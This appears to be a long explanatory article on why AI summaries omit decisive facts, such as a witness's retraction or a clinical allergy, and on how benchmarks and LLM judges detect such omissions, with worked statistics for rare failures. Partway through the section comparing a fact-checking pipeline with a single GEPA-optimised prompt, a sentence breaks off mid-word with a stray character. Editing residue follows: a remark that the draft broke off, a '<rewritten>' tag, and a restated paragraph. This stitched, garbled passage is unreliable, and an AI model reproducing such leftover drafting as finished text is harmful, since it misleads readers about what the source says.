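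Another possible starting point is past summaries, which Lin and Welch used to train a model to predict what clinicians include. But clinicians overlook things too. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, raters preferred the AI summary in 25 of 70 cases, partly because it had not left out important information.

### Minority views in summaries of public opinion

When a government summarises thousands of consultation responses, a fact worth keeping may be that somebody holds a particular view. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) benchmarks 18 models on summarising Americans' written opinions. To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives, and asked each participant whether most Americans would disagree with their opinion. A model trained on human ratings then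 scored how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1.

Every summariser represented the self-described minority less well than the other participants. The gap reached 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. The researchers then defined minorities differently, using software to find opinions with unusual content, such as an argument that tariffs help to start conversations about race. Most models again scored lower on these, by an average of 0.03 for tariffs and 0.04 for AI. Random groups of the same size differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size does not explain the result.

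The two definitions picked out largely different people, with an overlap below 10%. Many in the self-described minority held fairly common views but expressed them hesitantly, and the researchers suggest that this made the views easier to overlook. A summary may lose a witness's hedged retraction of an identification for the same reason, though nobody has tested this. The gaps are small, and the scoring model's ratings correlated only moderately (about 0.48) with people's ratings, so the evidence that the gaps run in a consistent direction is stronger than the evidence for their size.

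Whether a rare view is decisive depends on what the reader needs the summary for. An official who wants to know whether the public supports a tariff needs the proportions, which a view held by one person in a thousand barely affects. But an official drafting a regulation needs to hear about the single comment that identifies an unlawful clause. US courts require agencies to respond to significant comments on proposed rules, as *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) explains, and at least seven federal agencies report using AI to help analyse comments. Such an agency's list of facts that a summary must keep could include "any objection that we must answer", however many people raised it.

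### What summaries of customer calls leave out

Companies also use summaries of customer calls to decide what to do next. Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Spot the BlindSpots*, compared 2,500 real calls with summaries from 20 models along 15 dimensions, such as speaker, topic and sentiment. They measured coverage as the share of categories in the call that appear at least once in the summary.

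Coverage was nearly complete for speakers (98%) and parts of the call (98%), which fits the other evidence that recent models draw on the whole of a document. It was much lower for the agent's actions (67%) and repeated information (62%), and lowest for types of named detail, such as case numbers and callback numbers (54%). Mayilvaghanan and colleagues take this last figure to mean that summaries omit nearly half of all named entities. However, their formula counts types, so a summary that kept one of three telephone numbers would get full credit for telephone numbers.

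A missing case number, unlike a missing pleasantry, can make a summary useless to the next agent who takes the call. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues acknowledge that their study measured what the summaries neglected, but not the consequences. To turn their categories into a list of decisive facts, a company would have to specify how its staff use the information in each category.

### Removing a fact and asking what changes

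Removal gives a practical test for decisive facts. Let F be all the facts in the source and D(F) the decision that the reader would make if he or she knew all of them. Then a fact f is decisive if

D(F without f) ≠ D(F)

An office can apply this by taking a few old files and asking the people who handled them whether they would have acted differently without each fact. In the deposition example, the lawyer has to decide whether the case can rest on the witness's identification.

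| What the lawyer knows | Decision |
|---|---|
| The identification and the retraction | Look for other evidence |
| The identification only | Rest the case on the witness |
| The retraction only | Look for other evidence |
| Neither | Look for other evidence |

The retraction is decisive because removing it changes the decision. The summary must also keep the identification. Removing it would not change that decision, but it would change how the lawyer decides to prepare for the other side reading page 42 aloud. The definition works only if the office first writes down every decision the summary is meant to support.

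The test also has to remove every mention of a fact, not just one passage. The identification appears on pages 42 and 58, so deleting either page leaves it on the other, and a test that deletes one passage at a time would wrongly classify it as dispensable.

### How MED-OMIT weights a missing fact

Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues (2023), in *MED-OMIT*, automated a version of this idea for the part of a clinical note that records the patient's history. Doctors use that history to draw up a differential diagnosis, which is a list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. MED-OMIT uses a language model, GPT-4 in their experiments, for each of its steps:

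1. It extracts a list of separate facts from the conversation between doctor and patient.
2. It marks each fact as present in the summary or omitted. A partial omission counts, so "pain" does not cover "severe pain".
3. It produces a differential diagnosis of up to ten conditions from the full conversation.
4. It rates each fact's importance to that diagnosis as critical (a weight of 1), important (0.5) or other (0.1).
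5. For each condition, it groups the facts that support or count against it by the underlying bodily mechanism. A fact in a group of n facts gets a uniqueness score of 1/n.

An omitted fact counts for its importance weight or its highest uniqueness score, whichever is larger, and the summary's score is the sum over all omitted facts:

score = Σ max(importance, uniqueness)

In one example, a 49-year-old woman complains of fatigue and dizziness. The summary omits her low haemoglobin, which has an importance weight of 1, and her slightly reduced heart function, with a weight of 0.5. It also omits three facts weighted 0.1 each: a trip to Vermont, two cheeseburgers and the absence of breathing trouble. The weights add up to 1.8, more than half of it from the haemoglobin.

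The uniqueness score protects facts that matter only to an unlikely diagnosis. A patient's love of iceberg lettuce would normally have a weight of 0.1. If it is the only fact pointing to a Listeria infection, its uniqueness score is 1, and omitting it is penalized as heavily as omitting a critical fact. If fever, headache and chills all point to the same inflammation, each would score only a third, because a doctor who read about two of them could still infer the inflammation.

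MED-OMIT has the model judge how much each fact matters to the diagnosis, rather than removing each fact and producing the diagnosis again. This takes less computation, but the result depends on the model's medical knowledge. Schumacher and colleagues had three doctors check 330 judgements about individual facts. The doctors agreed with the model on whether the summary omitted the fact in 80% of cases, and on the fact's importance in 89.3%. The 89.3% is probably too high, because the doctors saw the model's importance rating before giving their own.

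Their results for eight summarising models also suggest that the weights are more useful for finding the worst omissions in a single summary than for choosing between models. GPT-4 omitted 3.72 facts per summary with a total weight of 2.41, and Llama 2 omitted 9.82 with a total weight of 6.45. The average weight per omitted fact was about 0.65 for both, and between 0.62 and 0.66 for all eight models. The better models omitted fewer facts, but those facts were on average no less important. Ranking the models by total weight therefore gives the same order as ranking them by the number of facts omitted.

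No equivalent exists for depositions. A developer could have a model simulate a lawyer's decisions and use them in place of a diagnosis, but would first have to check them against real lawyers' decisions.

### Facts that matter only together

Schumacher and colleagues note that the trip to Vermont could become critical if the doctor suspected Lyme disease, which ticks spread. Suppose a doctor will test for the disease only if a patient has both an expanding rash and a recent stay in an area where such ticks are common. Removing either fact from the full record changes the decision, so both count as decisive under the definition, as they should.

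When the rash and the trip matter only together, adding either one to a draft summary that lacks both changes nothing. A tester who tries one addition at a time would therefore conclude that neither fact matters. Removing facts from the full record instead avoids this error.

Removing facts one at a time has the opposite weakness when two facts support the same conclusion. If a second witness also retracts an identification of the same man, the lawyer will look for other evidence after reading about either retraction, so only removing both changes the decision. The definition can cover this case if it applies to sets of facts. A set is decisive if removing all of it changes the decision, and minimal if removing only part of it does not. A summary that keeps at least one fact from every minimal decisive set always leaves the decision unchanged. If the decision did change, the omitted facts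 would together form a decisive set, which would contain a minimal one from which the summary had kept nothing.

Nobody can run this test on every record. A record with 50 facts has 50 possible single removals, 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, and each would need a judgement about what the reader would do. The practical alternative is for an office to draw up a list of fact types from a few worked cases and apply it to all its records. Combinations can go on the list as conditions, such as "recent travel, if the record also mentions a rash or a fever".

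MED-OMIT only partly handles combinations of facts. It gives the rash and the trip a uniqueness score of 1 each if it places them in separate groups, but 0.5 each if it places them in the same group, as though one could replace the other.

### Severity grades and a length budget

One objection to making facts mandatory is that a summary must leave things out. A reader given forty mandatory items may gain little over reading the record itself, and the retraction may be as hard to find as it was in the transcript. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* acknowledges that a concise clinical note can legitimately omit facts from the consultation.

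Mayilvaghanan and colleagues gave nine models a prompt that warned against the specific gaps the researchers had found. Average coverage rose by 3.6 percentage points, and the prompt led most of the models to write longer summaries. Claude Sonnet 4 gained the most, 5.9 points, but its summaries more than doubled in length. GPT-4.1 gained 2.5 points with almost no change in length. An LLM judge gave all nine models lower quality scores after the change, so a buyer who relied on those scores would have preferred the less complete summaries.

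An office can manage the conflict by grading each type of fact and setting a fixed length for the summary. Fox and colleagues grade an error as critical if it would plausibly change clinical action or safety, supporting if it makes the record worse without changing what happens next, and peripheral if it has no plausible consequence. These grades need written definitions, because even leading models barely agree on them otherwise. A list for the lawyer in the deposition example might begin as follows.

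| Fact type | Grade | What the summary must include |
|---|---|---|
| A withdrawn or changed answer on a disputed point | Critical | Both answers, explicitly linked, with page numbers |
| An admission that damages the witness's own side | Critical | The admission, any qualification and the page number |
| A limit on what the witness could see or hear | Critical if the summary reports what the witness saw or heard | The limit, next to the observation it affects |
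| Dates and places that nobody disputes | Supporting | One mention, if there is room |
| The witness's employment history | Peripheral, unless expertise is in dispute | Nothing |

Suppose the budget is 400 words and a transcript contains five critical facts needing about 30 words each. They take up 150 words and leave 250, enough for 12 supporting facts at about 20 words each. If the transcript contains 18 supporting facts, the summary will omit six, which the office has accepted in advance. If the critical facts alone need more than 400 words, the summary should exceed its budget, or state that it is incomplete and give the pages the lawyer has to read. It should not silently drop a critical fact, since the grade exists to prevent that.

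Requiring summaries to include rare facts adds little to their average length. If 1% of transcripts contain a retraction and reporting one takes 30 words, the requirement adds an average of 0.3 words per summary. A list of required facts can therefore contain many rare types without making the typical summary noticeably longer. Entries that apply to every record add more length. For example, a clinic may want each summary to state whether the patient has allergies, has none or was never asked.

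The objection is strongest when almost everything receives the top grade. MED-OMIT's average weight of about 0.65 means a typical omitted fact scored above "important", partly because a fact gets full weight if it is the only one pointing to an unlikely condition. Anderson and colleagues' harm ratings suggest that a stricter selection is possible, since only 3.0 of the 16.4 errors per case had the potential for moderate or severe harm. An office can keep its selection strict by capping the number of critical fact types, so that anyone who wants to add one must name the decision it would change and the existing entry that should move down.

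## Building a test that detects omissions

Once an office has agreed which facts its summaries must keep, it needs a test that detects when one is missing. The usual tests do this poorly because they mainly examine text that is present. Overlap scores such as ROUGE count the words a summary shares with a reference summary, and LLM judges read the source and the summary and report the problems they find.

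### Why omissions escape ordinary checks

Suppose a 200-word reference summary has 20 words about a witness's retraction. A summary that copies only the other 180 words still contains at least 90% of the reference's words. A second summary reports the retraction but phrases everything differently, so it contains only 60%. A word-overlap score ranks the first summary higher, although only the second is safe to rely on. If the reference omits the retraction too, a summary can lose points for mentioning it, because some scores penalise extra words.

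An LLM judge can recognise a paraphrase, so it avoids marking a reworded fact as missing. It can check an invented statement by looking for support in the transcript. But an omission leaves no sentence in the summary to check, so a judge asked "is anything missing?" has to identify the missing fact itself.

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, gave 14 models a simple version of this task. They deleted about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and proposed changes to computer code, then showed each model both versions and asked which lines were missing. The best model averaged 71 on a scale where 100 means listing every missing line and nothing else. When they inserted stray lines into the poems instead, three of the models scored about 99.5 at finding them, compared with between 30 and 74 at finding missing lines.

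Marking each gap with a placeholder raised those models' average scores by 16 to 22 points. Fu and colleagues suggest that attention, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier text, has nothing to act on where text is absent. The result fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because a placeholder also shows where text is missing.

Newer models do much better on part of the benchmark. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), a paper on making AI evaluations easier to reproduce, reports that Claude 4 Sonnet scored 98.6 on poems and 100 on numbers. On code, it scored only 23 and 45 in two versions of the test. It found at least 92% of the missing lines but listed 13 or 26 lines per example when about four were missing. AbsenceBench's own leaderboard, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, covers 14 models and ranks Gemini 2.5 Flash first. There appear to be no published scores for the leading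 models of late 2026.

A high score on these tasks would be weak evidence that a model can catch important omissions in summaries. Fu and colleagues point out that a simple program could solve all of the tasks, and that a model that solves them may still overlook missing meaning. A summary is also harder to check than an edited poem because it deliberately leaves out nearly all of its source, so the judge has to identify which of the thousands of missing details matter.

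Two experiments in 2026 tested whether models detect gaps in meaning. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) reports that judges with up to 26 billion parameters passed 78% to 99% of worked solutions that lacked a required step. Some of those passes were defensible, since a reader could infer the step. The largest judge flagged 29% of fabricated facts but only 5% of deleted steps. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models review answer keys with planted errors. The models detected wrong entries six to seven times as often as missing ones.

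### An answer key built from transcripts

The most detailed test of how well judges detect omissions is *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, which appeared in August 2026 alongside *One note in three*, an audit of commercial scribes. Sebastian Fox, the lead author of both, works for Composo, a company that sells evaluation tools, and the team designed one of the two methods that did best. The team has released its note pairs, prompts and judgements on those pairs, so others can check the main results.

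Notes written by clinicians are a flawed answer key for such a test. The team had a model compare 98 of these notes, from two public collections of simulated consultations, with their transcripts. In every note, it found at least one discrepancy that could matter to the patient's care. The UK notes averaged 10.7 such discrepancies and the US notes 7.1. Missing facts were the most common kind, but some notes also recorded a guess as a diagnosis. For example, one doctor said "i think you've got a little contusion," and the note stated the contusion as definite.

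The team advises against relying on the 100% figure, because a single model did the auditing to a strict standard and the UK notes are meant to be brief. But even if the auditor was wrong about half the discrepancies, a typical note would still contain several real ones.

The team therefore built its key from the transcripts. One model call listed the facts that a complete note should contain, each with a supporting quotation, without seeing any note. Three more calls checked the list for unsupported, trivial or outside information. For 27 consultations, the human authors had written their own lists, and the model recovered 646 of the 650 facts in them. Recordings of spoken consultations were harder. The first prompt produced unusable lists for 33% of the UK consultations, partly because the model presented garbled audio as established fact. Corrections to the method reduced that to 7%.

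The team then repaired each clinician's note until it matched its list. This produced 98 nearly complete notes from which the team could delete one fact at a time, although 17 still failed the strictest check.

### Getting graders to agree on severity

A test also needs graders who apply the severity grades consistently. Without written definitions, two generations of one company's model graded the same 171 details and agreed with a kappa of 0.18, not far above chance. One model graded 52 of the details as supporting, and the other graded 37 of those as critical.

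The team then wrote a rubric with worked examples for the three grades and a fixed order of questions. The first question is whether the next clinician would plausibly act differently because of the error. The second is whether the error removes a safety net or creates a hidden risk, such as an unrecorded allergy. A yes to either question makes the error critical. If the choice between two grades is unclear, the grader assigns the lower one. With this rubric, models from two companies reached a kappa of 0.66 on 683 details. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cautions that the models and details, as well as the rubric, changed between the two measurements. On the original and harder comparison, agreement under the rubric was 0.50 to 0.56, so the rubric probably accounts for most of the improvement.

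The rubric also made the models stricter. One graded 64% of a set of details as critical with the rubric and 51% without it. An independent clinician applied the rubric to 12 findings from the scribe audit, matched the existing grade on nine and went one grade lower on three. A physician on the team had graded 20 others and differed on four, each time going one grade higher. Two careful people can therefore apply the same rubric and still depart from the existing grades in opposite directions. A law office could adapt the first question by asking whether the lawyer would plausibly act differently, and should have two lawyers grade the same sample before relying on the result.

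### How ordinary judges scored

The finished benchmark has 500 pairs of notes, each made up of a clean note and a copy with one known error. The error is an omission in 298 pairs and an added or altered statement in 202. The main evaluation used 495 of the pairs.

Deleting a fact completely was difficult because about a third of the facts in the clinical notes appeared more than once. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed the team's checks. The benchmark therefore records how much of each deleted fact remains in the note. The table gives invented examples for a note that has lost the line "allergic to penicillin".

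| What survives | Pairs | Example of what the note still contains | Best ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150 | No mention of the allergy | 0.690 |
| A fragment | 86 | "Had a rash as a child" | 0.607 |
| A full restatement elsewhere | 57 | "Avoiding penicillin because of her allergy", in the plan | 0.526 |

The last column gives paired discrimination, the share of pairs in which the judge scores the flawed note below the clean version, with ties counting as half. Guessing would average 0.5.

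The team tested eight judge designs by combining three two-way choices. A judge checked either faithfulness alone (whether the transcript supports everything in the note) or both faithfulness and completeness. It gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10. The team asked it either once or eight times. Each row below covers two designs, one asked once and the other asked eight times.

| Judge checks | Answer | Paired, added or altered content | Paired, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
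|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Yes or no | 0.88–0.90 | 0.50–0.51 | 10% | 7–9% |
| Faithfulness | Score | 0.91–0.94 | 0.55–0.58 | 1–2% | 2% |
| Both | Yes or no | 0.79–0.87 | 0.54–0.59 | 40–42% | 32% |
| Both | Score | 0.90–0.94 | 0.59–0.63 | 5–8% | 6–7% |

All eight designs were good at spotting added or altered content (0.79 to 0.94) and poor at spotting omissions (0.50 to 0.63). The last two columns matter more in practice, because a real office has no clean version of the note to compare with. The judges that flagged 40% of the notes with omissions also flagged a third of the clean ones. Human reviewers may not share this weakness, since physicians in an experiment the paper cites missed omissions about as often as they missed other planted errors.

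These figures come from one GPT-family model that could not reason before answering. The team reran two designs on a Gemini-family model, which did reason, and found the same contrast between added content and omissions. But one of those designs flagged 19% to 21% of the notes with omissions and only 1% to 4% of the clean notes. How well a simple prompt works therefore depends on the model, so a buyer should test the current model.

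The team tried five kinds of remedy: the three choices in the table, different wording, and software called GEPA that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better. Most only made the judge flag more notes or fewer notes overall, whether or not the notes had omissions. In one prompt, deleting the line "omissions are NOT errors" didn't help. Adding an instruction to report omissions raised detection from 13% to 26% without increasing false alarms, but the judge still flagged 12% of clean notes. GEPA's best rewrite for another judge improved paired discrimination by 5.2 points on the consultations used to select it, but did 2.3 points worse than the original prompt on new ones.

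Letting a plain judge reason helped more, raising its paired discrimination on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67 on a subset of pairs that no optimiser had used. Reasoning also improved the detection of added and altered content, so the difference between detecting those changes and detecting omissions remained.

### Listing the facts and checking each one

Detection improved when the team replaced the open question with many closed ones. The judge first lists the facts that the transcript establishes, then checks the note for each one by answering a specific question, such as "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?" MED-OMIT had already used this approach in 2023 to count omissions.

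*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* compares two versions of such a test. The first uses separate model calls. One call lists the facts without seeing the note, another removes weak items and grades the rest for severity, and a judge then marks each fact as present, partly present or absent. The software flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The second version is a single prompt that GEPA produced during an early search. Its instructions were to list the facts and then check them, but the judge was not originally allowed to reason before답

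That draft broke off with a stray character, and "before" added a detail that isn't in the original. This is the complete final version:

<rewritten>
The second version is a single prompt that GEPA produced during an early search. Its instructions were to list the facts and then check them, but the judge had no space to write out those steps. When the team allowed the judge to reason, it gave most clean notes 10 out of 10. The team then flagged any note that scored below 10 in at least two of three runs.

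| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Clean notes flagged (false alarms) | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Flagged when a full restatement survives | 0 of 57 | 4 of 57 |
| Paired discrimination, added or altered content | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the flag contains | The missing fact, its severity and a quotation | A score below 10 |

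The pipeline works only because it flags any absent critical fact instead of averaging its verdicts. On the subset that no optimiser had seen, clean notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average and notes with an omission contained 92.9%, since one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the average. Flagging notes whose average fell below a threshold caught 7.6% of the omissions, while flagging any absent critical fact caught 20.6% from the same verdicts, with the same false-alarm rate. Averaging over facts hides a single missing one, much as averaging over transcripts hides a rare group.

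Neither version can detect an omission when a restatement of the fact remains elsewhere in the note. The single prompt flagged 7% of those notes, about the same as its false-alarm rate. The omission matters even though the fact is still in the note, because in 55 of 61 cases the remaining mention was under a different heading, where a doctor who checks only the allergy section would miss it. A fact-by-fact check also passes the unlinked deposition summary, unless its list of facts includes the link.

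Another objection is that the benchmark may have favoured the pipeline, which resembles the method used to build it. The team replies that a cruder fact-by-fact checker with different prompts separated the pairs about as well, and that a physician sided with the pipeline on all ten notes where it disagreed with the best ordinary judge, without knowing which system had given which verdict. But that physician was one of the authors, and the team settled on both flagging rules after seeing some of the results, so an outside replication would be stronger evidence than either reply.

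The fact list can have omissions too, and if it lacks the retraction, the checker will pass a summary that also lacks it. Chen and colleagues tested models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on word lists where a rule fixed the right answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models scored 0.60 to 0.77 at judging whether a given word belonged, but only 0.26 to 0.48 at listing all the words that did. The recovery of 646 out of 650 facts suggests the problem is smaller for consultations. An office can reduce it further by having the model first search the transcript for each type of fact on the office's own list, such as changed answers.

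The thresholds also transferred poorly to real notes. The team ran both versions on 261 notes from the commercial scribes. The single prompt flagged 85% of the notes with a verified omission and 44% of those the audit had cleared, while the pipeline flagged 52% and 22%. Some of these false alarms may be real omissions that the strict audit did not count. After the team reset the single prompt's threshold on these notes, its detection rate was 32.2% and its false-alarm rate was 5.2%, compared with 29.9% and 9.8% for an ordinary judge. The prompt's advantage on real notes was therefore mostly fewer false alarms. The team did not reset the pipeline's threshold.

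### What a flag is worth

The value of a flag depends on how common omissions are. Let r be the share of summaries with an omission, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate.

share of flags that are right = d × r / [d × r + f × (1 − r)]

The table applies this to 100,000 summaries, using the rates measured on the benchmark.

| | Omissions in 10% of summaries | Omissions in 1% of summaries |
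|---|---|---|
| Pipeline: correct flags | 2,460 | 246 |
| Pipeline: false flags | 2,430 | 2,673 |
| Pipeline: share of flags that are right | 50% | 8% |
| Single prompt: correct flags | 3,690 | 369 |
| Single prompt: false flags | 5,580 | 6,138 |
| Single prompt: share of flags that are right | 40% | 6% |

The shares of correct flags are almost the same, 41% and 6%, when calculated from the single prompt's rates on real notes after the team reset its threshold. All of these figures are rough because the false-alarm rates were measured on few notes. The single prompt flagged 7 of 112 clean notes, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate from 3.1% to 12.3%. Its share of correct flags could therefore be between 25% and 57% in the first column, and between 3% and 11% in the second.

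A flag that is right 6% of the time can still be useful, since a summary chosen at random would have an omission only 1% of the time. Its usefulness depends on how much work it creates. Suppose that checking a named fact takes two minutes and rereading a whole record takes 30. At that 1% rate, the pipeline produces about 12 flags for each omission it finds, which take 24 minutes to check. The single prompt produces about 18, and because its flags don't name a fact, checking them takes nearly nine hours. Rereading records at random would take 50 hours per omission. The time saved could easily justify the pipeline's higher price per note, although the pipeline finds fewer omissions.

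Summaries that the single prompt doesn't flag can still have omissions. If 10% of all summaries have an omission, so do 7% of the unflagged ones.

An office can make flags more reliable by checking only the summaries of records that contain the kind of fact it wants to keep. If the office first finds the transcripts that contain a retraction, it can run the single prompt only on their summaries. Assuming that the benchmark's detection and false-alarm rates hold for those summaries, 96% of flags would be right for model B in the earlier example, which loses 80% of retractions. For model A, which loses 10%, 40% of flags would be right.

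### A test set for retractions

The scribe benchmark makes one known change to a summary and checks the edit. The same method can be used for depositions, but a retraction test changes the transcript instead. Because the tester knows where each retraction is, they can see whether the summariser reports it.

1. **Choose the transcripts and the claim.** Pick depositions in which a witness makes a claim that matters to the case and never withdraws it. Record every page that states or relies on the claim.
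2. **Write a matched pair.** In one copy, replace a later answer with a retraction. In the other, put an answer of similar length in the same place that leaves the claim standing. Some of these controls should express doubt about something else, such as "I couldn't swear to the time", so that a model can't pass by reporting every hedge.
3. **Vary the wording.** Include a plain withdrawal ("I was wrong, I can't say it was him"), a vague one that names neither the man nor the claim, and one in which the witness merely agrees when the lawyer suggests that it could have been somebody else. Add a partial one, such as "I only saw him from behind".
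4. **Vary the position separately.** Put each wording early, in the middle and near the end, always after the claim. With four wordings and three positions, 20 depositions give 240 pairs. If vague retractions appeared only near the end, the tester could not tell which feature caused a failure.
5. **Check the edits.** Ask a lawyer, and a model from a different company than the summariser's, whether the new answer really withdraws the claim, whether anything else has changed and whether the transcript still reads naturally. A lawyer who refers on page 230 to "the man you identified", without any mention of the retraction, may give the edit away. Discard pairs that fail.

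The 240 pairs are not independent, because versions of the same deposition share most of their text. The scribe benchmark treated each consultation as one observation for the same reason. The number of depositions needed depends on how low a failure rate the office wants to confirm. Anyone who uses some of the depositions to improve a prompt should keep all versions of the others out of that work, since GEPA's gains disappeared on new consultations.

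The tester scores each summary of a transcript that contains a retraction by asking closed questions about the summary. The third question below checks whether the summary preserves the linked meaning, and it must be asked separately.

| Summary | Reports the identification? | Reports the later doubt? | Makes clear that the doubt is about that identification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | Yes | No | No |
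| Withdrawal only | No | Yes | No |
| Both, unlinked | Yes | Yes | No |
| Both, linked | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A summary passes only if all three answers are yes. The tester should add a question about whether the summary overstates the change, for instance by reporting that the witness admitted lying. An LLM judge answering these questions should see only the questions and the summary, not the transcript. When the scribe benchmark's checkers could see the transcript, which always contained the deleted facts, they wrongly reported that those facts were still in the note. Before using the judge, the tester should try it on handwritten summaries of all four kinds and reject it if it passes the unlinked ones.

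The test should report both how often the summariser correctly includes a retraction that is in the source and how often it reports one that isn't. A summariser that ended every summary with "she later said she could not be sure it was him" might score perfectly on the first measure, but it would misrepresent every witness who retracted nothing.

Planted retractions are probably tidier than real ones, just as the constructed notes were tidier than those from commercial scribes. The office should add any real retractions it can find in closed files, including some that arrived on errata sheets, and report the results for these separately. If a summariser does much worse on the real retractions, the planted set is too easy, and the office can use the wording of the real ones to make it harder.

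## Measuring how often a rare failure happens

A test set of planted retractions can show that a summariser omits them, but measuring how often takes more cases. When the input is rare, such as a transcript with a retraction, the tester needs more transcripts of that kind. When the output is rare, such as an omission in one run out of thousands, the tester needs many runs on the same transcript, or a method that makes omissions more frequent and then corrects the measured rate for that increase.

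### What a random sample can establish

Suppose 1% of an office's transcripts contain a retraction, and the office tests a summariser on 1,000 transcripts chosen at random. The sample will contain about 10 retractions, although it could easily contain 5 or 15 by chance. If the summariser omits 2 of 10, its estimated failure rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56%.

This is the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval. Its lower limit is the failure rate at which a summariser would have a 2.5% chance of failing at least twice in ten cases, and its upper limit is the rate at which it would have a 2.5% chance of failing at most twice. The common shortcut of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives −5% to 45%, which includes impossible negative rates. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026)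 cites advice from emergency medicine to use exact intervals when events are rare or have not yet occurred.

The interval excludes the 80% failure rate of model B in the earlier example, so even ten cases can reveal a very bad summariser. But ten cases can't distinguish a summariser that omits 5% of retractions from one that omits half. A random sample would need about 30,000 transcripts to include 300 retractions.

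### How much a clean result proves

If a summariser fails on a share p of cases, it has a probability of (1 − p)^n of getting through n independent cases without a failure. The 95% upper limit after a clean test is the failure rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Ten cases without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 26%. It takes about 60 to show that the rate is below 5%, and about 300 to show that it is below 1%. Drug-safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that did not occur in a trial, including within age and gender subgroups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

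A test that requires a perfect score will often reject a good summariser. A summariser that fails in 0.5% of cases has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without a failure. An office willing to accept a failure or two can set that limit in advance and run a longer test.

| Failures in the test | Cases needed to show a rate below 5% | Cases needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
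| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The office has to fix the number of cases before it sees any results, because a tester who stops as soon as the figures look good needs a different calculation. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) makes this point when deriving the same limit for false alarms from a detector of AI-written text, and also warns against reading the limit as a probability about the system tested. A clean run of 299 means that a summariser with a failure rate of 1% or more would have failed at least once in 95% of such tests, not that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 1%.

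Standard software can hide all of this uncertainty. The ordinary bootstrap estimates error by resampling the test results, so if the test had no failures, no resample will have any either. *Scoring What Matters* (2026), a study of how to compare language models, notes that the bootstrap then returns an interval from zero to zero for the failure rate.

Related cases also make a clean result look stronger than it is. If the 240 pairs in the earlier retraction test were independent, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 1.2%. But if the summariser treats all versions of a deposition alike, the test effectively has only 20 cases and the limit is 14%. Real results will fall between the two. Repeated runs on the same transcript cause the same problem. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, cites a 2024 finding by Miller that standard errors that allowed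 for repeated answers could be more than three times the naive ones.

The meaning of a clean result also depends on how thoroughly the tester looked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thorough the detection was. If a checker catches only 37% of omissions, 300 summaries without a flag give an upper limit of 2.7% on the omission rate, rather than 1%.

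### Testing more of the rare cases

The easiest way to get 300 retractions is to search for them or insert them into transcripts, rather than wait for them to turn up in a random sample. Suppose the office tests 300 transcripts with a retraction and 300 ordinary ones. The summariser omits the retraction in 30 of the first group, a failure rate of 10%, and loses some other decisive fact in 12 of the second, a rate of 4%.

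The raw failure rate, 42 out of 600 or 7%, describes no real workload, because half the test transcripts contain a retraction and only 1% of the office's transcripts do. To recover the overall rate, the tester weights each group's rate by its real share:

overall rate = 0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 4% = 4.06%

This design estimates the average slightly less precisely than a random sample of 600 would, with a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points instead of 0.8. But it narrows the interval for retractions to roughly 7% to 14%. The random sample would have included about six retractions.

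The weights must be estimated too. If someone reads 1,000 random transcripts and finds 10 retractions, the true share could be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8% at the 95% level. This range hardly affects the overall failure rate, but it does affect the expected harm. If a missed retraction counts as 50 units of harm, as before, the expected harm is between about 0.06 and 0.13 per transcript. A sample of n transcripts with no retractions still gives an upper limit on the share, about 3/n at the 95% level. *SignalCount* (2026) describes a system that estimates how many documents in a large collection meet a criterion and reports "fewer than" a certain number when it finds none. The system uses the 90% level, which lowers the limit to 2.3/n, so a report should always state the level.

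Reweighting corrects for the number of cases in each group but not for how difficult they are. Suppose 240 of the 300 retractions were planted and 60 were real ones from closed files, and the summariser omitted 12 of the planted ones (5%) and 18 of the real ones (30%). The combined rate of 10% is then far too low for real transcripts. Adding more planted cases would narrow the interval around the combined rate but move that rate even further below the rate for real transcripts.

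The real cases alone give an interval of roughly 19% to 43%, which is wide but comes from the right kind of transcript. Using 30% instead of 10% raises the overall failure rate only from 4.06% to 4.26%, but it about doubles the expected harm, from 0.09 to 0.19. Real cases can also mislead if the office found them by searching for phrases such as "I was wrong", because they will then include too few of the vague retractions that a summariser is most likely to miss.

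### Figures to report beside the average

The table extends the earlier comparison of models A and B. It assumes that a tester ran each model on 300 transcripts containing a retraction and that the observed rates match the true ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 95.94% | 96.23% |
| Success rate on retractions, with 95% interval | 90% (86% to 93%) | 20% (16% to 25%) |
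| Average harm per transcript | 0.090 | 0.430 |
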